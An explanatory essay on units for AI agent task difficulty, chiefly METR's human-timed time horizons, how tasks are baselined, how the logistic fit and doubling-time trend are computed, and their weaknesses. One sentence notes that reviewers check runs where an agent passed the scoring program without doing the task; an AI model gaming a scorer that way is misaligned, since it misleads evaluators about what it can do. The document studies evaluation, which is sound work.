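# Choosing units for AI task length and difficulty

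## What a unit of task difficulty must do

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, read and write files, search the web, and keep going until it finishes a job or uses up its budget. Evaluators measure how capable an agent is by giving it jobs and counting how many it completes. The count means little unless they can also say how demanding the jobs were, which requires a unit of difficulty. The unit might be the hours a person would need, a position relative to other tasks, a count of the agent's actions or the resources it uses, or an expert's rating. The choice matters in practice because some safety decisions depend on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that many developers have committed to deciding on safeguards by measuring what their models can do. Someone has to state the relevant levels of ability in some unit.

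An *agentic task* is work that an AI system does over many steps with tools, and that the evaluator scores at the end, as success or failure or by degree. The same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators run the agent on each task several times. The *success rate* is the share of runs that succeed. A *task suite* is the whole set of tasks in an evaluation, and a *task family* is a group of similar tasks within it, such as several data-conversion jobs that differ mainly in their files. The *anchor* is the outside quantity, such as human time, in which the evaluator expresses a scale of difficulty.

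Much of the evidence comes from a few organisations. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Epoch AI is a research group that builds benchmarks and publishes data on AI progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, partners with METR and helps fund it.

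### Why percentages do not compare

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. OpenAI measured 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the model has to operate a computer. Astra may be worse at using a computer than at advanced mathematics, or the builders of OSWorld 2.0 may have chosen tasks nearer the limit of what models can do. We can't tell which from the percentages, because each depends on the tasks as much as on the model.

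Benchmark builders often choose their tasks with current models in mind. Kwa and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered the questions against the best models of the time, so low initial scores were part of the design. The practical minimum and maximum scores also differ between tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that mistakes in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

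A benchmark can separate models only within a narrow range of ability. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was much better. The later o1 and o3 would both do nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models fail too few of its tasks for it to measure them. This now happens quickly. Ho and colleagues counted FrontierMath Tier 4 among their most challenging benchmarks, and within about a year Astra had nearly saturated it.

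Anyone who wants to follow progress over several years, or to compare GPT-2 with a current model, therefore needs a scale that outlasts individual tests. But Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that if one system beats another on some tasks and loses on others, there may be no single scale of capability that fits both. The data are fairly encouraging. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically), and 0.68 for benchmarks from different subject categories. Some of that agreement probably comes from newer models being better at nearly everything, so it is weaker evidence about models of the same generation. There are also large exceptions. METR (2026) reports that the tasks AI can manage in visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, measured by how long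 they take people, than those it can manage in software. A single scale is therefore usable as a summary within a domain but riskier across domains.

### Length, difficulty and kinds of scale

A task's length is how much work it contains, and its difficulty is how likely an agent is to fail at it. Longer tasks are often more difficult, so people use the words interchangeably, but a short task can be difficult and a long one easy. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning problems, which people solve quickly but AI has found hard, and other tasks that would take people an extremely long time but AI very little.

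Even within one suite of software tasks, knowing how long a task takes an expert helps predict an agent's success rate across many tasks of that length, but is little help in predicting whether it will succeed on any one of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

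Anyone can inflate a task's length by combining separate tasks, so METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could work on them at the same time. Debugging a complex system for many hours does count as a long task, because each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

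How much information an evaluator's numbers carry depends on the type of scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the operations that make sense on them. An *ordinal* scale gives only order. The standard example is mineral hardness, ranked from 1 to 10. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the equal gaps between those numbers don't correspond to anything in the minerals. On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius, equal steps do mean equal differences. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Durations also allow ratios because they have a true zero, so two hours is twice as long as one.

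The type of scale matters whenever someone takes an average or draws a trend line. Stevens noted that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal. Perrier classifies leaderboard rank as ordinal, so a model that climbs from tenth place to fifth has not necessarily improved as much as one that climbs from fifteenth to tenth. Hours are equal steps of duration, but an evaluator who uses them to represent difficulty also assumes that equal steps in time (or in the logarithm of time, where each doubling counts as one step) are equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Stevens's classification does not justify that assumption, and some critics argue that no existing measure of AI capability has been shown to be more than ordinal.

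### One bug, four kinds of unit

The following task and all its numbers are invented. A small company uses an open-source invoicing program that miscalculates the total by a cent whenever a customer pays in two currencies. The agent, which has never seen the program before, receives the code, the bug report and a command line. Tests hidden from the agent then check whether the repair works.

**Human time.** A contractor who is good at programming but new to this program needs three hours for the repair. The program's maintainer, who wrote the currency code, needs 20 minutes. Both times are accurate, though they differ by a factor of nine. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps when they timed people on a small set of METR's own software issues, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers'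 times would have predicted. A human completion time must therefore state what kind of people it describes. METR uses such times to calculate an agent's *time horizon*, the human completion time of tasks at which it predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of describing AI this way to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) by lengths of time instead of as a single threshold. Ngo defined a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most experts on most kinds of mental work when each expert has only a time *t* per task. The time limit applies only to the experts, and the system may take longer. A one-second AGI would have to outperform most experts at trivia and at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at exam problem sets and most tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI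 at supervising large projects or writing a new operating system. Ngo specified experts because laypeople have too little experience of most tasks for the comparison to mean much.

An early objection to Ngo's proposal was that summarising an enormous book and doing original engineering research are very different tasks for a language model, even if each takes a person a month. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of all one-month tasks at once, but argued that it would master them closer together than one would otherwise expect. METR's narrower version concerns a particular suite of mainly software tasks and a stated success rate, whereas Ngo had spoken of most cognitive tasks and of beating most experts.

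**Position among other tasks.** *Relative anchoring* places a task by comparing it with tasks whose positions are already known. For example, an evaluator with 20 reference tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest, might find that the invoice bug belongs between the 13th and the 14th. This comparison gives only an order. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate models' ability and tasks' difficulty from the same record of passes and failures, also gives distances. Ho and colleagues used a related method to put 179 models and 38 whole benchmarks on one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. These methods don't require timing anyone. However, the distances depend on the statistical model. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), some measurement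 theorists object that one could stretch or squeeze such a scale without changing the order and get an equally valid fit.

**Counts of steps, tokens or money.** The agent repairs the invoice bug in 60 steps, where a step is one action, such as opening a file or running a test. It reads and writes 900,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or interactions it requires, and treats that number as a property of the task and its environment, regardless of who attempts it. But an evaluator usually sees only how many steps a particular agent took, which also depends on the agent. An agent that guesses the cause at once might take 15 steps to make the same repair, while one that pursues the wrong causes might take 300.

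**An expert's rating.** A senior programmer might read the bug report and the correct repair, then rate the task 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. A *difficulty rating* like this can also be a skill grade or an estimated time. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes several in use. Cybench, a set of security challenges, has levels from very easy to hard, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, sorts its tasks into bands of under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. A rater would put the invoice bug in the one-to-four-hour band if thinking of the contractor, but in the band from 15 minutes to an hour if thinking of the maintainer.

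### Five demands

A unit has to do several jobs at once, and each of the four kinds does some of them badly.

A unit of task difficulty must make sense to people who have never looked at the task suite. "Three hours for a contractor" meets this requirement. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 has a capability of about 2.6, and they concede that it isn't clear what this means. They suggest using the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, but admit that few readers could say what a system two such jumps further on could do. Human time is easier to understand, but it sounds clearer than it is. METR has had to explain repeatedly that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent works alone for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

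The unit must also predict whether AI succeeds, or it measures something other than difficulty for AI. Human time does this fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that the success rate on a task, averaged over models, fell steadily with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect fit). Price did not predict success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success at it. METR has no explanation for this result, though one would expect more expensive jobs to be longer and harder.

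A unit of difficulty should represent the same increase in difficulty anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks from 79 families, and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of time. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

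A unit must also be practical to measure, and timing people takes many hours. For their 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, or *baselines*, totalling 2,529 hours, and they still had to rely on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. In the larger suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% of the tasks lacked usable timings. Longer tasks take more hours to baseline. At about four attempts per task, METR's usual number, the invoice bug would take 12 hours of contractors' time. A task of one working month, or 167 hours, would take 668 hours, not counting attempts by people who gave up.

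Finally, the unit should not change when models do. The contractor's three hours will still be three hours after the next model comes out, provided the contractor works without AI help. Measurements taken from agents' runs change with the model. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor GPT‑5.6 Sol took roughly 75 on the same tasks. Scales that evaluators fit to AI results can drift as well. Ho and colleagues had to fix WinoGrande's difficulty at zero before they could compare one fit with another. They also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet scored well, so those values should change as better models arrive. This requirement is in tension with the one about cost, since fitting a scale to AI results saves the evaluator from paying people to do the tasks. An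 expert's rating is cheap and need not change when a new model appears, but it rests on a judgement that nobody has checked by timing people on the task.

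## Timing people on the tasks

To get a human completion time, an evaluator writes a self-contained task with an automatic scorer, recruits people who could plausibly do it, gives them the agent's instructions and tools, and times them. The evaluator then decides whether failed attempts count and combines the remaining times into one number. The choices made at each step affect the result. METR thinks that different conventions for human times could change a model's time horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, and that using one convention throughout matters most.

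### Writing a task that has a length

In its guide for outside contributors, METR asks for each task's prompt, required steps, likely bottlenecks, time and cost for a person, and scoring. METR's main collection is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). Each task has written instructions, starting files such as code or data, and a program that scores the result from 0 to 1. Where partial scores are possible, METR sets a target score that counts as success for both people and agents. Someone must complete the task at least once to show that it is possible. METR staff did many of these trial runs under looser conditions, so Kwa and colleagues left them out of the human times.

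A task also counts as long only if the work has to be done in sequence, which is why METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. Suppose an evaluator did count them that way, and an agent had a 90% chance of solving each problem. Neither passing nor failing would measure the agent's ability to do longer work. If the evaluator required 80% correct answers overall, the agent would almost certainly pass and would seem able to do six months of full-time work, although it had never done anything longer than an hour. If the evaluator required all 1,000 answers to be correct, the agent would almost certainly fail, but only because it makes occasional mistakes on one-hour problems.

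METR applies the same rule to searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts, since many people could each search a piece of it. The rule is harder to apply to real projects, most of which can be only partly divided. Two programmers can write separate parts of a program, but someone first has to decide how the parts will fit together. METR excludes only tasks that split trivially, so evaluators must judge the intermediate cases. A reasonable test of whether a task splits trivially is whether ten people could finish it in a tenth of the time without talking to each other.

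### METR's three sources of human times

**HCAST.** Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks from 46 families, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest take people about a minute and the longest about 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the contractor works out the rules for converting data from one format to another by studying examples, then writes a program that does the conversion. In an eight-hour task, the contractor tries to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

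The contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They could use the internet but not language models, according to METR's recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*. About 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists measured times for 76 of the 97 tasks, with an average of just under four successes for each. Researchers estimated the times for the other 21 tasks.

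**RE-Bench** consists of seven open-ended research problems in machine learning, such as repairing a language model with scrambled internal representations of words. The problems have no natural end point because a contractor can nearly always improve the result a little more, so METR gave people eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues set the threshold for success at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

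RE-Bench thus measures how well people do in eight hours, not how long they take to reach a given result. Someone might reach the threshold in three hours and spend the other five improving on it, and the task would still count as eight hours long. The contractors were also allowed to use AI tools on RE-Bench, so their scores may be too high, as may the threshold for agents, which is based on them.

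The **Software Atomic Actions (SWAA)** are 66 single steps from a programmer's work that take people between one and 30 seconds. In one, the person chooses which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues needed such short tasks because GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, and HCAST has none shorter than that. METR's usual way of timing people adds seconds or even tens of seconds, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. For SWAA, METR employees used a web application built for the purpose. Its timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. They made four attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each fill-in-the-blank question, and 236 of the 249 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues started with 71 questions and removed those that more than one person failed.

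| | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the 2025 paper | 97 | 7 | 66 |
| Human time | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours | 1 to 30 seconds |
| People | Outside contractors | Outside contractors | METR employees |
| Their goal | Reach a target score quickly | Get the best score in 8 hours | Answer one question |
| Length of the task | Geometric mean of successful times, or an estimate | Fixed in advance | Geometric mean of successful times |

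### The clock, the limit and the pay

HCAST contractors could take breaks at any time, and the clock stopped during breaks but ran while they read the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might contain as little as two and a half minutes of the work it is supposed to measure. The same few minutes of overhead hardly matter on an eight-hour task. An evaluator who cares about short tasks can start the clock after the reading, as METR did for SWAA, but must then be careful when comparing the results with times that include reading.

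METR paid contractors for up to eight hours on a task. Some limit is necessary, since a person who is stuck could otherwise bill indefinitely, but the limit affects which completion times the evaluator sees. If a typical contractor would need ten hours, only unusually fast ones will finish within eight.

Pay also affects how people work. Contractors on a plain hourly wage have no reason to hurry. METR's recruitment notice offered $100 an hour plus two bonuses, both based on the average time that contractors took. Contractors who succeeded earned $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest of them earned another $100 for each hour. Suppose contractors take three hours on average to repair the invoice bug described earlier. The fastest repairs it in two hours and earns $200 in wages, $150 for succeeding and $300 for being fastest. Another succeeds after five hours and earns $500 in wages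 and $150 for succeeding. Both receive $650, so the faster contractor loses no pay by finishing early.

The disadvantage is that a contractor who gets stuck may earn more by submitting a guess, or by giving up and starting a different task. Kwa and colleagues think their payments encouraged this. Paying only for success would give people a reason to persist, but some would probably refuse any task they might fail.

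### Failed attempts

METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times. Kwa and colleagues say that using them would have meant learning how the chance of success rises with time on each task, which would have taken many more attempts. They also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption, or a lack of expertise in the subject.

Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people would need 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 hours for a task, but the limit is eight hours. The geometric mean of all five times (explained below) is 8.2 hours, but the evaluator sees only the three successes, whose geometric mean is 5.8 hours. If the same people did a task a quarter as long, all five would finish, and the evaluator would correctly record about two hours. In the records, the first task would be only 2.8 times as long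 as the second, instead of four times. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be largest on their longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, can make use of the failures. It would treat a failed attempt of five hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than five hours. David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on HCAST and the time-horizon paper, discusses this option in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He thinks it would be good to include failures by people with reasonable expertise, but that METR would need more people per task to do it well. The usual methods also assume that people who stop early would have done about as well as those who kept going, which is doubtful when they stop because they are stuck.

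The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a more basic worry about timing only people who can do a task. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may take about as long as someone multiplying 67 by 34 by hand, yet the equation seems harder because fewer people can solve it. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out how much expertise a task requires. Models could already answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can, but still failed at fairly ordinary errands, and METR wanted to measure what they lacked. On this view, METR is right to ignore failures by people who never learned the subject. But its method also discards failures by qualified people who worked hard and ran out of time, which do show that a task is long.

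### Combining the times

Suppose that three people succeed at a task, in 30, 60 and 240 minutes. The arithmetic mean is 110 minutes and the median is 60. METR uses the geometric mean, which for *n* times is the *n*th root of their product:

(30 × 60 × 240)^(1/3) = 432,000^(1/3) ≈ 76 minutes.

Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back gives the same answer. Measured in doublings from 30 minutes, the three times are 0, 1 and 3. Their average is 1⅓ doublings, which again gives 76 minutes.

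The geometric mean suits these data because people's times differ by multiples. Some people take two or four times as long as others, and Kwa and colleagues found that the times are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. One very slow person can dominate an arithmetic mean. If the slowest of the three had taken 480 minutes instead of 240, the arithmetic mean would have risen from 110 to 190 minutes, but the geometric mean only from 76 to 95. The median would have stayed at 60, because it doesn't depend on how slow the slowest person was. With only two attempts, the median equals the arithmetic mean.

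Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better than the arithmetic mean did. METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean would raise the average times by about 25%. The arithmetic mean would be the right choice for a company budgeting for contractors, because the company has to pay slow contractors for all their hours.

The evaluator also has to decide how many attempts to collect for each task. In an analysis of the assumptions behind its time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. On METR's statistical model, the factor falls to about 2 with two successful attempts, 1.8 with three, 1.65 with four and 1.4 with ten, so going from one attempt to four helps much more than adding another six. Extra attempts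 don't reduce errors that all the attempts share, such as those caused by a time limit that is too short.

How much precision is worth paying for depends on the purpose. Random errors in individual task times had little effect on METR's long-run trend, since its tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. The money should probably go to more tasks if the goal is to measure a trend, but to more attempts if the goal is to learn whether a particular task takes four hours or eight.

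### Long tasks and tasks that nobody finishes

Timing people gets expensive quickly as tasks get longer. Nearly all of the 2,529 hours that Kwa and colleagues collected went on 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, an average of about four and a half hours each. At the rates in METR's recruitment notice, four successful attempts would cost $5,600 for an eight-hour task and about $117,000 for a task of one working month (167 hours), including bonuses. Some people will fail, so the evaluator has to pay for more than four attempts to get four successes. Writing long tasks is expensive too. Until November 2024, METR offered contributors $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task, which comes to $2,400 for an eight-hour task and about $50,000 for a month-long one.

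METR has mostly not paid for such measurements. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimated times. The five may well be the suite's five remaining RE-Bench tasks, for which METR had fixed the eight hours in advance. If so, METR has not measured how long people take to finish any of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more.

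Some tasks have no measured time because nobody succeeded at them or nobody tried. Rein describes a cybersecurity task that involves breaking a modified version of an old hashing algorithm (a method of turning data into a short fingerprint). He believes that METR never timed anyone on it and only estimated its length. For HCAST tasks without a successful attempt, the researchers based their estimates on informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks. Such estimates are somewhat less accurate than a single timed attempt.

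The alternative is to drop every task that nobody finished under timed conditions, as METR dropped the SWAA questions that several people failed. This does little harm among tasks of a few seconds, where a failure usually means the question is bad. But it would also remove the long tasks that an evaluator needs to test the best models. An evaluator could instead keep each unfinished task and record only a minimum time, such as "more than eight hours", but METR's calculation requires a single number for each task.

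Random error probably also makes the longest times in the suite too high, according to METR's analysis of its assumptions. A task is more likely to end up among the longest if the people timed on it happened to be slow, or if the researcher guessed too high. Leaving out failures has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The newest models' scores depend most on long tasks, so METR acknowledges that if its estimates for those tasks are systematically wrong, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

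### Times from hacking competitions

Hacking competitions provide human times without the evaluator having to pay anyone to do the tasks. In a "capture the flag" contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, and the organisers record when each team submits it. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, built a benchmark from 40 such challenges from four competitions. They measured difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the first team took. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a range almost as wide as HCAST's. First-solve time also predicted AI performance quite well. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved nothing that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, but they succeeded in most attempts at the challenges below that time.

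A first-solve time is the time taken by the fastest team in a contest, which is often several people working together. It will be much shorter than the time a typical professional needs, and it falls as more teams enter. Suppose the typical team needs four hours for a challenge, and teams vary as much as METR's contractors do. The first solution would typically arrive after about 75 minutes with ten teams, 35 minutes with 100, and 20 minutes with 1,000. An evaluator who combines contests of different sizes will therefore get difficulty estimates that partly reflect how many teams entered.

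The fastest teams may also have an advantage that has little to do with the challenge itself. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered AI agents in two contests. They asked the leading human teams in one contest how they had kept pace with the agents, and the players credited long experience with competitions and the standard techniques for such puzzles.

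Organisers who keep detailed records can provide measurements closer to METR's human times. Hack The Box, the company that ran both contests, rates a challenge's difficulty by the median time participants take between first opening it and submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov used this measure for the larger contest, which 8,129 human teams had entered. The median does not shrink as more teams enter, and it excludes the hours before a team opens the challenge. But it presumably includes any time the team then spends sleeping or working on something else. It also covers only participants who found the flag, so it has the same bias as METR's times from successful attempts. Petrov and Volkov found that the best agent could solve challenges that took the median participant about an hour.

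Competition times are becoming less reliable as measures of human speed because contestants now use AI. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that agents reliably solve some kinds of challenge in live events but still struggle with others. A fast solution in a recent contest may therefore be partly or wholly AI-generated. Older contests are less affected by AI use, but their solutions have been public for longer, so models are more likely to have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues chose contests from 2022 to 2024 to reduce that risk. An evaluator who wants both new challenges and human times now needs a contest whose organisers ban AI and can enforce the ban.

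## Turning task times into a time horizon and a trend

Once every task has a human time, METR runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates. Kwa and colleagues introduced this method in March 2025. METR has since enlarged the task suite and corrected a mistake in its calculations, but the method is otherwise the same.

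### From runs to a curve

Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task. METR's results page describes an evaluation with six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all. METR first chooses and adjusts the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, on a separate small set of tasks. After the main runs, reviewers look for cases where the agent passed the scoring program without doing the task, and check that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

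METR counts a run as a success if it reaches the task's target score and as a failure otherwise. When Kwa and colleagues used the partial scores directly instead, they estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at nearly two hours, about twice their main estimate. They thought this was too high, because on most tasks it is easier to average half marks than to match a person half the time.

The curve has the formula

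success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The evaluator estimates *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the logarithms are natural ones, each doubling of the human time multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2^(−β).

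Take an invented model with *h* = 120 minutes and β = 0.8. Each doubling of task length multiplies its odds by about 0.57, which gives these predictions:

| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 24 hours | 12% |

To estimate *h* and β, METR looks for the values that make the observed results most probable. In practice, this means maximising the sum, over all tasks, of

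*w* × [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *S* is the share of runs that succeeded, *p* is the success rate that the curve predicts, and *w* is a weight. The weight is 1/√*n* for a task from a family of *n* tasks, so a family of 16 similar tasks has as much influence as four unrelated ones.

Because of the logarithms, confident wrong predictions lower the sum the most. When the agent fails a task, the sum falls by 0.69 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and by 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore change the whole curve, which was a problem for the best models.

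### The 80% horizon

Many users care more about what an agent can do fairly reliably than about what it does half the time. The same curve gives the horizon at any success rate. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the expression inside σ must equal log 4:

β(log *h* − log *t*) = log 4

log *t* = log *h* − (log 4)/β

*t* = *h* · 4^(−1/β).

For the invented model, this is 120 × 4^(−1.25), or about 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. In the first version of their paper, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

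METR warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement of reliability. The fitted curve has only two parameters, *h* and β, and its two halves mirror each other on a logarithmic scale. The invented model's 50% horizon of two hours is about 5.7 times its 80% horizon of 21 minutes, so its 20% horizon must be about 5.7 times two hours, or about 11 hours. If the model started solving a few more very long tasks, the fitted curve might flatten, and the 80% horizon could fall even though the model did no worse on any task.

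Horizons at very high success rates are even harder to measure. The formula gives the invented model a 99% horizon of 23 seconds, but this figure would be almost meaningless. METR thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed more than 98% of the time, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

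### What a two-hour horizon means

GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent's own running time is usually much shorter than this. METR explains that agents take fewer actions than people because they can often write code in one go and don't need to look up as much.

GPT-5's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of about that length. It always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. This matters when the agent can try again. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, five independent attempts would produce at least one success on 97% of tasks. But if it cannot do a third of them, no number of attempts will raise its success rate much above two thirds.

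A two-hour horizon is also a poor guide to which jobs someone can hand over to an AI. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious or hard to detect. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take a person longer to fix.

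An agent with an eight-hour horizon is not necessarily about as capable as a person who has eight hours. Kwa and colleagues tested the comparison by fitting the same kind of curve to their contractors' attempts. METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task, but their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues think this estimate is artificially low, partly because of the payment scheme described earlier. An agent can therefore have a longer horizon than the contractors without being better than people at tasks of that length.

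### From horizons to a doubling time

To estimate how fast AI is improving, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × release date.

Each increase of 1 in log₂ *h* doubles *h*, so the doubling time is 1/*b*. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249). Their current version, which includes later models, gives 207 days (166 to 240). The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate, doubling about every 204 days.

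The first and last models in the series give a rough check on the fitted trend. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. This is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in just over six years, which comes to about 190 days per doubling. The fitted line rises a little more slowly because o3 lies above it.

Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so fitting a logistic curve does not force later models onto an exponential path. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic trends, and both fitted the horizons badly. A METR employee offered an explanation for the exponential trend in a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. The tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time, and models' raw scores on them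 have risen at a roughly constant rate. If each year's models can do the next equal slice of the suite, and each slice contains tasks several times longer than the last, the horizon grows exponentially under almost any sensible curve. The growth rate still depends on which tasks are in the suite.

METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many randomly resampled copies of the data. To make each copy, METR draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. The same item can appear more than once or not at all. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

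The confidence interval for a single model's horizon is wide, historically about a factor of two in each direction. The trend is more certain because most of the error in the horizons is shared across models. If the sampled tasks are unusually easy, every model gets a longer horizon, which raises the whole line but hardly changes its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the same pattern when allowing for errors in the human times. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

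For forecasts, an error in the slope is much worse than an error in the horizons. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching a month would take one more doubling, about 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

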